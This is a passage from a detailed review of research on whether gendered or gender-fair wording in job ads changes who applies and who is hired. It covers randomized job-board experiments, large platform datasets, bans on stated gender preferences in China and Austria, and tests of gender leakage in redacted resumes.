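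Del Carpio and Fujiwara analysed 2,201 ads, which drew 104,680 applications. They inferred applicants' gender from first names, which is easier in Spanish than in English, and failed for only 1.6%. Women made up 14.6% of applicants to the average unedited ad. Across all ads, the edit changed this share by −0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.69. The 95% confidence interval is therefore:

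−0.1 ± (1.96 × 0.69) = −1.5 to 1.3 percentage points

The edit could have raised women's share by at most about 1.3 points, which is less than a tenth of the original share.

This limit is a little too low for the ads that the edit changed, because many ads needed no editing. About half had an English job title, and 43.5% of the unedited ads had no gendered words in the title or job description. The edit raised that figure to more than 85%, so it made those sections gender-fair in only about 42% of ads. If the edit had no effect on the other ads, the upper limit for the ads it changed is about 3 points (1.3/0.42).

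### Ads that stood out from their neighbours

The average may combine larger effects on some ads with smaller effects on others. Someone who searches the board for a design job sees a list of recent design ads, and a gender-fair ad stands out more if the others use masculine nouns. Del Carpio and Fujiwara defined an ad's neighbours as ads with similar titles posted within three days of it. If a design ad has seven neighbours and the board has assigned three of them to the edit, its share of treated neighbours is 43%. This share is random too, because the board assigned each ad separately.

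In the quarter of ads with the smallest share of treated neighbours (about 20% on average), the edit raised women's share of applicants by 3.7 percentage points, a relative increase of about a quarter. In the other ads, the estimates were slightly negative and not significant. The January 2025 version of the paper, *Do Gender-Neutral Job Ads Promote Diversity?*, reported a rise of 3.9 points, with a standard error of 1.5 and a confidence interval of about 1 to 7 points.

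The overall effect was −0.1 points, so the effect in the other three quarters of the ads must have averaged about −1.4 points. Del Carpio and Fujiwara don't conclude that the wording discouraged women in those ads. If the effect there had faded to zero, the overall effect would be about 0.9 points, still within the confidence interval. The data are consistent with a benefit that disappears as the wording becomes common, but they don't show how fast it disappears.

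Several checks support this reading. The pattern disappears when Del Carpio and Fujiwara replace an ad's real neighbours with similar ads posted one or two months later, which its applicants couldn't have seen beside it. It also weakens as they widen the window around the posting date. A causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches for characteristics that change a treatment's effect, ranked the share of treated neighbours as the most important. This analysis used the same data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

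The paper's history is a reason to doubt the neighbour result. In the June 2023 version, Del Carpio and Fujiwara reported a benefit in a different subgroup, non-remote jobs in fields that already had a reasonable number of women. In the latest version, they find no clear difference between remote and non-remote jobs, and no difference by women's share of applicants alone. The abstract of their trial registration lists the number, quality and gender of applicants as outcomes but mentions neither subgroup. Researchers who look at enough subgroups will usually find one with a significant effect. The neighbour result has a better rationale than most, since the share of treated neighbours is random and a theory predicts the direction of the effect, but it needs a replication in which the researchers name the subgroup in advance.

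### Wording as a signal

Del Carpio and Fujiwara think women read gender-fair wording as a *signal*, a visible choice that reveals something about the employer that they can't observe directly. A woman may reason that an employer who writes "ingeniera/o" is more likely to offer flexible hours or have other women on the team. This inference is sound only if employers with those traits use the wording more often than other employers do.

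Suppose a job board has ads from 200 employers, 60 of which are good places for women to work. Half of those 60 write gender-fair ads, compared with a tenth of the other 140. The board then starts rewording randomly chosen masculine ads.

| Masculine ads that the board rewords | Gender-fair ads from good employers | Chance that a gender-fair ad comes from a good employer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 44 | 68% |
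| Half | 45 of 122 | 37% |
| All | 60 of 200 | 30% |

In the last row, the wording doesn't help a reader tell good employers from bad ones, because the share of good employers is 30%, the same as among all employers. Before the board intervened, only 30 of the 156 masculine ads (19%) came from good employers, so a woman who avoided them was usually right. Editing every ad removes that warning without changing the employers, just as removing ageist phrases does.

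Get on Board picked the ads to edit at random, so the edited wording was not evidence of how inclusive an employer was. Any woman who applied because the employer seemed inclusive was relying on a false signal. By the same argument, an automatic checker that rewrites every customer's ads would weaken the signal, and so would a law requiring neutral wording. If employers comply with the EU's requirement for gender-neutral job titles, a German or Spanish employer will gain little by using them.

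Del Carpio and Fujiwara tested the account directly by surveying women who had trained with Laboratoria, a non-profit that prepares Latin American women for tech jobs. Each of the 546 women rated two invented ads, one masculine and one gender-fair, in random order. They knew the ads were invented, but also that their answers would influence their later job recommendations. The table shows how much higher the women rated gender-fair ads than masculine ones on scales from 0 to 10, according to the January 2025 version.

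| Statement | First ad seen | Second ad seen |
|---|---|---|
| I would apply if qualified | −0.3 | +1.3 |
| This job is attractive | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| The company has an inclusive culture | +0.5 | +2.1 |
| The company offers good work-life balance | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| I have the required qualifications | 0.0 | +0.3 |

Women who saw a gender-fair ad first were no keener to apply than women who saw a masculine one first. The wording mattered mainly when they had just read the other kind of ad, which fits the idea that wording has to stand out to have an effect. The wording changed their view of the company but had no significant effect on whether they thought they were qualified, as one would expect if they were learning about the employer from it. Statements about the company's commitment to diversity had smaller effects than gender-fair wording on most questions.

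The contrast may also have made some women realise what the researchers were studying and adjust their answers. Del Carpio and Fujiwara doubt this, partly because the diversity statements should have prompted the same reaction and mostly didn't. But two ads that differ in their noun endings are a stronger hint than a diversity statement, which is familiar company language. The women's beliefs about inclusiveness probably did change, though it is less certain by how much.

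If the signalling account is right, gender-fair wording would stop attracting extra women soon after most employers adopted it. It might still have slower effects that an eight-month experiment can't measure, such as on whether girls picture themselves as engineers.

### Where the extra women came from

The women who applied to the ads that stood out may have made an extra application, or they may have applied there instead of to another ad, which would be displacement. If edited ads drew women's applications away from neighbouring ads, women should make up a smaller share of applicants to unedited ads with many edited neighbours. Del Carpio and Fujiwara found no such decrease and conclude that most of the applications were probably additional.

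This is weak evidence, because displacement would be hard to see. The average ad had about 47 applicants, so a rise of 3.7 percentage points means fewer than two extra women per ad. An ad in the group with the largest effect had about six unedited neighbours. If the extra women had all come from those six, each would have lost an average of about 0.3 female applicants, or roughly 0.6 percentage points. In the January 2025 version, the estimates for unedited ads have standard errors of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points, which are too large to detect such a small loss.

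Fewer applications from men could also account for part of the rise. The estimated percentage increase in women's applications was at least twice as large as the fall in men's, but neither estimate was precise. Del Carpio and Fujiwara suggest that a better test would show some people many gender-fair ads and others few, then count every application each person makes. This test would be hard to run without people noticing.

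### Three characters in a German job title

Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle (2026), in *The Gender of Opportunity*, made a smaller edit to a wider range of jobs. They worked with Workwise, a German job platform that also distributes its ads to other websites. In the distributed ads, they randomly gave each job either its usual masculine title, such as "Entwickler" (developer), or the gender-fair title "Entwickler:in", and left the rest of the ad unchanged. They analysed 1,898 ads from September 2021 to November 2022.

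Across all the ads, the gender-fair title made no significant difference to the number of applications, the number from women, or women's share. Gorny and colleagues had planned separate analyses of three job categories. In business and management, they found that women sent about 2.4 more applications per ad. Compared with an average of 4.9, this is close to the 50% increase they report.

| Job category | Women's share of workers | Applications per ad, masculine title | Applications per ad, gender-fair title | Estimated change in women's applications, without controls | With all controls |
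|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT and development | 16.3% | 15.2 | 14.5 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Business and management | 43.9% | 10.7 | 12.9 | +2.1 | +2.4 |
| Marketing and sales | 54.0% | 16.7 | 13.1 | −2.1 | −0.9 |

The averages for all applications come from the online appendix. The last two columns come from Tobit regressions, a method for data with many zeros. A Tobit estimate describes the change in an ad's underlying appeal, which can be too low to attract any applications. Multiplying the estimate for women's applications by the share of ads that received any from women, about 70%, gives roughly the change in actual applications. On that basis, the average business ad gained about 1.7 applications from women, an increase of about a third. The uncertainty matters more than this correction, because the estimate of 2.4 has a standard error of 1.2 and its confidence interval runs from almost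 zero to 4.7, or from almost no effect to nearly double.

Gorny and colleagues found no significant loss of male applicants in any category. In business and management, total applications rose by slightly more than women's applications did, so men probably didn't stay away. But in marketing and sales, total applications were 22% lower with the gender-fair title, a difference that narrowly missed significance without controls, so there could be a real loss of men that the study didn't detect.

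The two groups are also unequal in size, with 1,004 ads using masculine titles and 894 using gender-fair ones. Assigning titles by coin flip would produce a gap this wide only about once in 80 tries. Gorny and colleagues had dropped ads that never went online, which could have affected one group more than the other. The remaining ads were similar across the two groups in company size, length and most other respects, so the imbalance probably didn't create the result.

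### One category out of three

Gorny and colleagues also explain their results by signalling. In their account, a job title changes women's minds only if their expectations aren't already settled. Women assume that IT jobs are in male-dominated workplaces, and a colon in the title won't convince them otherwise. They already expect to find women in marketing, so the title adds nothing. Their expectations for business and management fall in between.

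The theory fits the results, but it could have fitted different results almost as well. If the effect had appeared in IT, one could have said that a sign of inclusiveness matters most where such signs are rarest. Gorny and colleagues preregistered the three categories but not which of them would show an effect, so the explanation for the middle one isn't a prediction that the experiment confirmed.

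Testing three categories also makes it more likely that one will appear significant by chance. The p-value for women's applications in business and management is about 0.046. A simple correction multiplies it by three, giving 0.14, which is well short of significance. A better test compares the categories with each other. Business and management does differ from marketing and sales (p = 0.04), but part of that gap comes from the negative estimate in marketing. Without controls, the fall in marketing was as large as the rise in business and about equally close to significance, so treating only the rise as real would need a justification.

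An experiment can find no average effect even when one group does respond, particularly if another group responds in the opposite way. But a subgroup result found alongside a null average is a reason to run another experiment, and an employer shouldn't expect 50% more women because of it.

The two job-board experiments support each other less than their shared theory suggests. Del Carpio and Fujiwara found their effect in tech jobs, while Gorny and colleagues argue that women's expectations about IT are too fixed for a title to change. The difference could be due to how much of the ad was edited, since Get on Board's staff changed whole ads and the effect was similar for ads whose English titles they left alone. In a later analysis that they hadn't registered, Gorny and colleagues also found a marginally significant increase (p = 0.057) in women's applications to IT jobs at companies outside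 the IT industry.

Gorny and colleagues' other evidence is more helpful. Women clicked on business ads with gender-fair titles about 40% more often, as expected if the title itself attracts them, because they see it before anything else. In a laboratory study with 136 students, women again clicked more on gender-fair business titles, but the result was only marginally significant. Eye-tracking found no sign that they looked at those titles for longer. Gorny and colleagues conclude that the titles changed what women thought of the job rather than just drawing their attention, but a study this small could easily miss a difference in where people look.

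They also asked 178 people with hiring experience to design job ads, with a possible bonus if a job seeker applied. Support for gender equality was a better predictor of choosing a gender-fair job title than the belief that it would attract women. When people choose such a title freely, it is therefore a fairly reliable sign that they support gender equality. They also expected it to put men off, which may help explain why employers don't use it more. The form of the title may matter too. *Effects of gender sensitive language in job listings* (Hetjens and Hartmann, 2024) found, in data from the German job board StepStone, that the link between a job title and women's share of views varied with the kind of gender-fair wording.

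### Interviews and hires

Kang and He's test at the investment firm ends with the applications. So does the German experiment, although a score that Workwise calculates for each applicant's fit with the job showed no fall in quality. Only Del Carpio and Fujiwara followed some applicants further. Employers on Get on Board can use an online board to mark candidates as discarded, selected or hired, but many don't, so each later stage covers fewer ads. The January 2025 version gives these estimates of how the edit changed women's share, in percentage points:

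| Stage | Ads | Women's share, unedited ads | Few treated neighbours | About half treated | Most treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,201 | 14.6% | +3.9 | −1.7 | −0.4 |
| Not discarded | 1,714 | 15.7% | +4.6 | −1.3 | +1.3 |
| Selected | 774 | 17.5% | +5.3 | −5.4 | +0.5 |
| Hired | 508 | 20.2% | +10.1 | −8.6 | +7.9 |

Where few neighbours were gender-fair, the extra women seem to have passed employers' first screening. The estimate of 4.6 points is significant, and the latest version gives a similar estimate of 4.3.

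The figures for hires are much less reliable. The 10-point rise has a standard error of 7, so its confidence interval runs from about −4 to 24 points. The estimates also go up, down and up again as more neighbours become gender-fair, whereas a fading signal should produce a steady decline. They average 0.2 points when weighted by the size of the three groups. Employers who record their decisions on the board may also differ from those who don't.

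For the unedited ads, women make up at least as large a share of hires as of applicants, although the two shares come from different sets of ads. Del Carpio and Fujiwara take the results as a sign that few women hold these jobs partly because few apply. If so, attracting more female applicants is the right place to start.

An experiment by the economist Pinger changed which benefits a job ad stressed, rather than its coded words, and tracked interview invitations. Highlighting career advancement drew more men to entry-level jobs, including well-qualified men, and led to more invitations. Highlighting flexibility drew more women and men, but there was little evidence that they were better qualified or a better fit.

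## Job-board data and bans on stated gender preferences

The experiments on employers' own ads left wide margins of error because even the largest covered only about 2,200 ads. Job boards hold records on hundreds of thousands of ads, enough to detect very small differences. But employers chose the wording of those ads themselves, so an ad that attracts more women may differ from the rest in many ways besides its wording. Bans on openly asking for men or women partly avoid this problem because they change many ads at once, for reasons unrelated to any particular job.

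### 590,000 messages to recruiters

*The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process*, by Emilio Castilla of MIT and Hye Jin Rho of Michigan State University, uses two years of records from a North American recruiting platform. The records cover nearly 300,000 postings, more than 485,000 job seekers who viewed them, and more than 590,000 inquiries from those job seekers to recruiters. Castilla and Rho used word embeddings to score how feminine each posting was overall, according to MIT Sloan's *Gendered Language in Job Postings Has Little Effect on Applicant Behavior*. Words like "cooperative" raised the score, and words like "assertive" lowered it. They inferred each job seeker's gender from the first name.

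MIT Sloan's *Altering gendered language in job postings doesn't help attract more women* reports that when a posting's language scored one standard deviation more feminine (0.005 on the study's scale), the probability of an inquiry coming from a woman rather than a man was 0.3% higher. If women send 400 of every 1,000 inquiries, that is about one extra inquiry from a woman. Going from a very masculine posting (two standard deviations below average) to a very feminine one (two above) would add about five. The average posting drew only two inquiries, so no single employer would notice the change. The recruiter's gender made just as little difference.

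Castilla and Rho then ran an experiment with about 2,500 job seekers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. After a survey, they offered everyone a link to a part-time job as a research project assistant, and about 1,500 people clicked. Each of them saw one of three versions of the ad, chosen at random. One used words like "supportive" and "sensitive", another used words like "assertive" and "outspoken", and the third used neither kind. The ad named "John", "Jennifer" or nobody as the contact. Women were more interested in the job than men, but neither the wording nor the recruiter's gender significantly changed how likely they were to apply.

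Castilla and Rho conclude that "tweaking" the language of ads does little for diversity, a result they call unexpected. Castilla suggests that employers recruit through women's colleges and professional associations instead.

### How far the null result goes

One objection is that the score, which sums up a whole posting in one number, may be unreliable. Mihaljević and colleagues compared German checkers and found that such scores can agree poorly. Random noise in a score makes its link with behaviour look weaker than it is. In the simplest case, the measured effect per standard deviation equals the true effect multiplied by the correlation between the score and the tone that readers perceive. If that correlation is 0.5, the measured effect of 0.3% implies a true effect of 0.6%. For the true effect to be 5%, the correlation would have to be about 0.06, which would mean that the score barely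 measures perceived tone. The true effect may therefore be somewhat larger than the measured one, but it is probably not large.

A single score could also hide differences between the effects of individual words. If "aggressive" deters women and "strong" doesn't, the average is of little use to a recruiter deciding which word to delete.

Who uses the platform may be a more important limitation. These users were already looking for work and had opened the posting, and sending a recruiter a question takes less effort than applying. The data don't include women who gave up on engineering years ago, perhaps partly because of its ads. If masculine wording gradually affects which fields women consider at all, Castilla and Rho couldn't have detected that effect.

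Employers' reasons for choosing their words could bias the result in either direction. Ads for jobs that employ many women tend to use more feminine wording, which would exaggerate the apparent effect of wording. But an employer that has trouble attracting women may add welcoming words, which would hide a real effect. Castilla and Rho controlled for other differences between postings but couldn't observe why a recruiter chose a word.

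Random assignment removes this problem in the online experiment, but the experiment is much less precise. Suppose that half of the 1,500 readers were women and that half of all readers applied. About 250 women would have read each wording, so the margin of error for the difference between two wordings would be about nine percentage points. If one wording raised women's application rate from 50% to 58% and left men's at 50%, the effect could easily have gone undetected, even though women's share of applicants would have risen from 50% to about 54%. That is roughly the change Kang and He reported at their investment firm.

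The platform data are therefore the stronger evidence. They make it unlikely that ordinary differences in wording between American ads have much effect on which job seekers get in touch, but they can't rule out a larger effect for a particular job or an ad with extreme wording.

### Wording and the workforce in 28.6 million ads

Hu, Denier and colleagues (2024), in *Language in job advertisements and the reproduction of labor force gender*, studied whether wording affects who works in an occupation. They used 28.6 million UK ads from January 2018 to June 2023, collected by the data company Lightcast, and scored each ad from 0 to 100 on each of the six parts of their word inventory. A score of 100 is the most feminine on the four parts about gender and marks the most diversity language on the other two.

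The ads fall into 189 groups, each combining one of 21 industries with one of nine broad occupations, such as managers in construction or care staff in health and social work. A national survey of 782,189 workers gave the percentage of women in each group. The table shows the estimated change in that percentage for each extra point on a scale.

| Type of wording | Change in women's share (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
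|---|---|---|
| Feminine pronouns and nouns | −0.074 | −0.142 to −0.006 |
| Feminine trait words | −0.260 | −0.505 to −0.016 |
| Feminine work roles | −0.096 | −0.186 to −0.006 |
| Family-friendly terms | +0.313 | +0.037 to +0.589 |
| Diversity policy | +0.102 | −0.001 to +0.206 |
| Diversity culture | +0.072 | +0.005 to +0.138 |

If the results are taken at face value, adding words like "caring" to ads reduces the share of women in the workforce, while mentioning parental leave or flexible hours raises it. Diversity language had no detectable effect on the share of workers from ethnic minorities.

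The estimates are very large. An increase of one standard deviation in feminine trait wording (22.9 points) would lower women's share of the workforce by about six percentage points, and the same increase in family-friendly wording would raise it by seven. Some group averages also show the opposite pattern for trait wording. Ads for care staff in health and social work average 69 on the trait scale, and 83% of those workers are women, while ads for construction managers average 49, and 17% of those workers are women. The conclusion that feminine trait words reduce women's share depends on the statistical method.

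### What an instrumental variable does

The word "caring" in a job ad may attract women, but a mostly female team may also be more likely to use the word, so a correlation between wording and workforce gender can't separate the two effects.

An *instrumental variable* is something that changes the wording but has no other connection with the number of women. A coin flip is ideal. When Get on Board randomly chose which ads to edit, the choice could affect who applied only through the edit. Without a coin flip, researchers look for something in the data that works like one, and use only the differences in wording that it explains. In the simplest case:

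effect of wording = difference in women's share linked to the instrument / difference in wording score linked to the instrument

Hu, Denier and colleagues use the number of words in the ad and its square as their instruments. They argue that longer ads contain more cues and that there is no known theory in which length itself affects who works in an occupation.

### Why ad length is a poor instrument

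An ad's length predicts its score, because the scoring program adds up a value for every word in the ad and doesn't divide by the number of words.

The trouble is that Hu, Denier and colleagues use the same instrument for all six kinds of wording, each in a separate calculation. The top line of the formula, the link between ad length and women's share, is therefore essentially the same every time. In this example, ads that are 100 words longer come from groups with 0.6 percentage points more women:

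| Type of wording | Change in score per 100 extra words | Calculation | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity culture | +8.3 | 0.6 / 8.3 | +0.07 |
| Family-friendly terms | +1.9 | 0.6 / 1.9 | +0.32 |
| Feminine trait words | −2.3 | 0.6 / −2.3 | −0.26 |

These inputs are invented to give results close to the published ones. They show how slightly more women in groups with longer ads can alone make family-friendly wording look helpful and feminine traits look harmful. The sign of each apparent effect depends only on whether longer ads score higher or lower on that scale. Longer ads could easily score as more masculine on traits, because the trait words the team added to older lists include more than twice as many masculine entries as feminine ones.

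The published results fit this explanation well. Ignoring signs, the six estimates divided by their standard errors are 2.1, 2.1, 2.1, 2.2, 1.9 and 2.1. One association rescaled six times would produce such similar ratios, whereas six separate effects probably would not.

Ads for skilled trades in construction, where 1.2% of workers are women, average 82 on pronouns and nouns, among the most feminine scores of all 189 groups. They average 10 on diversity culture, among the lowest. Both scores may be due to short ads, which would have few masculine pronouns to lower the first score and few diversity phrases to raise the second.

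Even if the six results were separate, they would undermine each other. The calculation for trait words assumes that an ad's length affects women's share only through those words. That assumption is false if longer ads also contain more family-friendly terms and those terms attract women. Length may also be linked to women's share for reasons unrelated to coded wording. For example, women in the UK are more likely than men to work in the public sector, and public employers may write longer ads.

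Hu, Denier and colleagues' estimates depend on the small correlation (0.063) between ad length and women's share. If it were zero, the estimated effects would be about zero too. Yet they defend their use of ad length by citing this low correlation as evidence that length varies more or less at random. They also report a standard test that found no conflict between the estimates from ad length and those from its square, but both come from the same word count, so they would probably share any flaw.

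The outcome measure is also a problem because the percentage of women in each group is a single figure for the whole period. The calculation therefore relates an ad from 2023 to a workforce that includes people surveyed in 2018. Most of those people got their jobs before the ad appeared. After correction for the number of tests, none of the six results is significant at the 5% level, although the team considers its conclusions unchanged. The estimate for family-friendly terms was 0.27 points lower in 2021–2023 than in 2018–2020.

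This study is therefore not a good reason for employers to swap feminine trait words for masculine ones. The result for family-friendly terms is more believable, mainly because they describe the job. A parent who applies because an ad offers part-time hours is responding to the hours themselves, which the employer has to provide even if a checker suggests the phrase.

### How workforces shape ads

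Hu, Denier and colleagues use a better instrument to estimate the opposite effect, that of the workforce on ad wording. Their instrument is the gender makeup of each industry and occupation in 2001–2002. For each extra percentage point of women in a group, its ads score 0.28 points higher on feminine traits, 0.20 higher on feminine work roles and 0.08 higher on family-friendly terms.

This instrument also has a weakness, because the content of a job tends to stay the same over time. Nursing involved caring for people in 2001 and still does, so today's ads would mention caring whoever wrote them. Even so, the evidence supports the suspicion that a correlation between feminine wording and female applicants partly reflects the kind of job.

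Some employers seem to use the wording of their ads to compensate for the makeup of their workforce. Statements about diversity policy are much more common in groups with few ethnic minority workers than in groups with a medium share. Hu, Denier and colleagues suggest that minority job seekers may see such statements as just for show, or that later screening cancels out their effect.

### Clicks on German job titles

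Hetjens and Hartmann studied the step before an application, when a job seeker sees a list of titles and decides which to open. The job board StepStone gave them counts of views by men and women for ads from 2020 to 2022. They kept 256,934 ads with at least 100 views each, which together had 47.9 million views. StepStone took users' gender from their profiles or, when that was missing, used a program to guess it.

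Since 2019, German employers' standard practice has been to add "(m/w/d)" to a masculine title to show that the job is open to men, women and people of other genders. This or a similar addition appeared in 89% of the ads. Hetjens and Hartmann compared the other forms with this usual title, allowing for differences between eight job sectors. The last column converts their results into women's share of views for a job where women would make up 50% of views under the usual title.

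| Form of title | Example ("teacher") | Ads | Women's share of views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine with an addition | Lehrer (m/w/d) | 228,461 | 50% |
| Masculine with an asterisk | Lehrer* | 4,138 | 52% |
| Neutral | Lehrkraft | 3,856 | 53% |
| Capital I | LehrerIn | 190 | 53% |
| Slash | Lehrer/in | 7,121 | 55% |
| Asterisk, underscore or colon before the ending | Lehrer:in | 9,850 | 55% |
| Both forms | Lehrerin oder Lehrer | 24 | 56% |
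| Feminine only | Lehrerin | 3,294 | 57% |

Titles with the feminine ending "-in" generally did best. The bare asterisk did little, although it is meant to include everyone. If the titles caused these differences, visibly naming women matters more than declaring that anyone may apply.

But employers didn't choose titles at random. A firm looking for a secretary may write the feminine "Sekretärin" because it expects a woman, and more women would open that ad whatever its title. Splitting the ads into eight sectors doesn't correct for this, because the sectors are too broad. Many neutral titles in health are for nurses, who are mostly women, while many in logistics are for warehouse specialists, who are mostly men. Ads with neutral titles therefore get a high share of female views in health and a low share in logistics.

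Hetjens and Hartmann checked this by looking only at titles beginning with "Pflege" (care or nursing). Among these, neutral titles had the lowest share of female views, and more explicit forms had higher shares. This restriction removes much of the difference between occupations, but not between employers. A hospital that writes "Pfleger:in" may also be more likely to offer part-time work or have a better reputation among women.

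The results are also less certain than their tiny p-values suggest. The analysis treats all 47.9 million views as independent, although one person can view many ads and one employer can post many. The figure for titles with both forms comes from only 24 ads. Gorny and colleagues assigned titles at random, so their experiment is better evidence that a title can attract clicks from women, though they found this effect only in business and management. Data on clicks and titles also don't show who was hired.

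### A job board that deleted "men" and "women" overnight

Explicit requests for a particular gender are a stronger signal than gendered wording, and they are still common in some countries. XMRC, a job board in the Chinese city of Xiamen, let employers choose a preferred gender from a menu, and job seekers could see the choice. On 1 March 2019, after an official order, the board removed this field from every ad without warning employers or job seekers.

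Kuhn and Shen (2023), in *What Happens When Employers Can No Longer Discriminate in Job Ads?*, compared the same ads before and after that day. Their sample has 116,725 ads and 3.1 million applications. About 12% of the ads had asked for women, 13% had asked for men, and the rest hadn't stated a preference. These estimates are from Kuhn and Shen's 2021 working paper, and the published version differs only slightly:

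| Outcome | Before the change | Estimated change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Women's share of applications to jobs that had asked for men | 5.6% | +4.0 |
| Women's share of callbacks for those jobs | 4.8% | +3.0 |
| Men's share of applications to jobs that had asked for women | 10.0% | +13.4 |
| Men's share of callbacks for those jobs | 6.8% | +9.9 |

The shares jumped in the first week and stayed higher for at least six months. No similar jump occurred at the same point in the lunar calendar in 2018, so a seasonal explanation is unlikely. The gender mix of callbacks did not change significantly in jobs that had never stated a preference.

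Employers mostly considered the new applicants. Women who applied for jobs that had asked for men got callbacks at 87% of the men's rate before the change and 73% after it. For men who applied for jobs that had asked for women, the figure rose from 65% to 69% of the women's rate. Many employers apparently didn't hold their stated preference very strongly.

Jobs that had asked for women and jobs that had asked for men both became more mixed, but men gained more than women. Women sent fewer applications to former women's jobs, while men kept applying to former men's jobs. If both kinds of ad produced equal numbers of callbacks, women lost roughly three callbacks in former women's jobs for every one they gained in former men's jobs. Kuhn and Shen found no significant fall in a woman's chance of a callback per application across the job board as a whole. Still, an employer or government hoping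 to help women in particular might be disappointed.

The change also had little effect on segregation in the most segregated occupations, such as driving, electrical work and nursing, perhaps because people can't gain a trade qualification within six months. The former men's jobs that women entered paid about 12% less than former men's jobs in general.

Some ads also stated a preference in the job description, which the board did not edit. Removing the field had a 60% to 70% smaller effect in those ads. In ads with no such text, the effect was 10% to 13% larger than the overall estimate. A tool that removes one signal may therefore achieve little if another signal with the same meaning remains.

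Employers posted all of these ads before the change, so they had no chance to replace "men" with a coded phrase. The study can't show whether employers did so in new ads, which would be a form of displacement. Kuhn and Shen also had no data on hires and had callback data for only 62% of applications.

### Austria's campaign and actual hires

In spring 2005, Austria's equal treatment ombud began telling employers and newspapers that stating a preferred gender in a job ad was illegal. *Gender Preferences in Job Vacancies and Workplace Gender Diversity* (Card, Colella and Lalive, 2025) reports that more than 40% of vacancies on the largest job board stated a preference at that time, and fewer than 5% did within a year. Card, Colella and Lalive linked the vacancies to employment records, which show who got each job.

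After the campaign, the researchers could no longer see which employers would have asked for men or women, so they used earlier vacancies to predict this. They then compared changes in hiring between vacancies likely to have stated a preference and those likely to have stated none. This *difference-in-differences* method removes any trend that affects both kinds of vacancy equally, such as a general rise in women's employment.

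Card and colleagues found that women's share of hires rose in jobs that employers would probably have aimed at men, and men's share rose in jobs they would probably have aimed at women. Firms that had tended to ask for one gender also employed more of the other. They found no effect on firms' survival, total employment or average wages, so the wider choice of applicants doesn't seem to have harmed employers.

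A minority of employers used stated preferences to make their workforce more mixed. In a 2021 version of the research, Lalive, Card and Colella note that most preferences matched the firm's existing gender mix, but some were for the gender underrepresented at the firm. Kuhn and Shen point out that the ban had a segregating effect for those vacancies. A word list has the same problem if it deletes "we particularly welcome applications from women" along with "men only".

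Austria's change was less sudden than Xiamen's, and the law behind it also covered promotion and pay. Because caseworkers at the public employment service also recommended vacancies to job seekers, part of the effect may have come from changes in whom they sent. Even so, Austria provides the only evidence in this area that links a change in ads to large numbers of hires.

### Why deleting "men only" differs from deleting "competitive"

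A woman who reads "men only" in a job ad can infer that applying is probably a waste of time. In *Gender-Targeted Job Ads in the Recruitment Process*, Kuhn, Shen and Zhang found that on the Chinese board, 95% of callbacks for jobs with a stated preference went to the requested gender, mainly because few people of the other gender applied. When they compared ads for the same job title at the same firm, a request for men lowered women's share of applicants by 15 percentage points, far more than Castilla and Rho's 0.3%.

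The word "competitive" in a job ad is much weaker evidence of who will get the job than a stated gender preference, since many employers who write it have no preference between men and women. Deleting it therefore gives a job seeker little reason to change her mind about applying.

Explicit requests are also easier to remove correctly, because a menu with three options leaves no doubt about what the employer chose. Grammatical gender is a less clear signal than a menu choice but a clearer one than a word like "competitive". Kuhn and Shen note that in Spanish, someone has to judge whether "abogado" (a male lawyer, or any lawyer) is a request for a man.

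Kuhn and Shen are more hopeful about removing coded words than this comparison suggests. They think that if unconscious stereotypes lie behind many explicit requests, removing subtler signals could also do a lot to integrate jobs. Their results support part of the argument, since employers were more open to the new applicants than their ads had implied. But those applicants came because the change removed a clear warning. If coded wording deters few people, removing it will bring in few new applicants, however open employers are to them.

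Word lists may be most useful where job ads still explicitly request a gender. Kuhn and Shen found recent examples in India, Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria, Mexico and Russia. Where such requests are already illegal, a checker mostly has only weaker signals to detect.

Employers can also express a preference without putting it in the ad's text, where a checker could find it. Online platforms have let some of them choose the age and gender of the people who see a job ad. Kuhn and Shen warn that this targeting could segregate jobs more than "men only" ads did, because a woman who never sees the ad doesn't know the job exists.

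## Attempts to recover gender from redacted resumes

After an employer has deleted the names, pronouns and other listed words from a batch of resumes, a program may still be able to guess which ones came from women. Researchers have tested this on real resumes, resumes written by language models, recommendation letters and short biographies. The programs nearly always did better than chance, but the margin varied widely, and one published figure is misleading.

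### Measuring what is left

A leakage test uses texts about people whose gender is on record. The researcher redacts the texts, trains a classifier to guess gender from most of them, and tests it on the rest. If its guesses on the rest are no better than chance, the test has found no leakage.

The usual measure is the *AUC* ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random woman as more likely to be female than a random man. Suppose the classifier scores two women at 0.8 and 0.4, and two men at 0.6 and 0.3. The woman has the higher score in three of the four possible woman-man pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

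A high AUC proves that redacted resumes still reveal gender. They may also reveal it when the AUC is low, because a better classifier could find signals that the first one missed.

The test also needs records of gender, which many employers that use word lists don't have. These employers could guess gender from first names before deleting the names, as Kang and He did for some of their applicants, though some guesses would be wrong.

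### Resumes from eight IT firms

Parasurama and Sedoc's study of 709,000 resumes is the early benchmark. A company that analyses hiring data supplied the resumes, along with each applicant's self-reported gender and whether the employer called the applicant back.

Men and women often apply for different jobs, so a classifier could score well by learning that receptionists tend to be women. To limit this, Parasurama and Sedoc paired each man's resume with a woman's where they could. Each pair had the same level of degree in the same broad field, experience within two years of each other, and similar skills and job titles. This left 348,000 resumes, half from each gender, and lowered the classifier's AUC from 0.88 to 0.85 before any redaction.

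They then removed one kind of signal after another. The simpler of their two main classifiers uses only the words in a resume and gives more weight to words that are rare in other resumes. The other, BigBird, is a language model for long documents that also uses context.

| Text removed from the matched resumes | Classifier | AUC | AUC within the same job posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word-based | 0.85 | 0.83 |
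| Names, emails and links | Word-based | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| The above and 29 gendered words | Word-based | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| The above and hobbies | Word-based | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| The above and hobbies | BigBird | 0.82 | 0.80 |

Deleting names helped most, and deleting hobbies made almost no difference. After all three steps, the simple classifier could still pick out the woman in three pairs out of four. BigBird did so in more than four pairs out of five from the same redacted text, so an employer that tested only the simple classifier would have underestimated the leakage. Scores within a single job posting are only slightly lower, so differences in the jobs people applied for explain little of the result.

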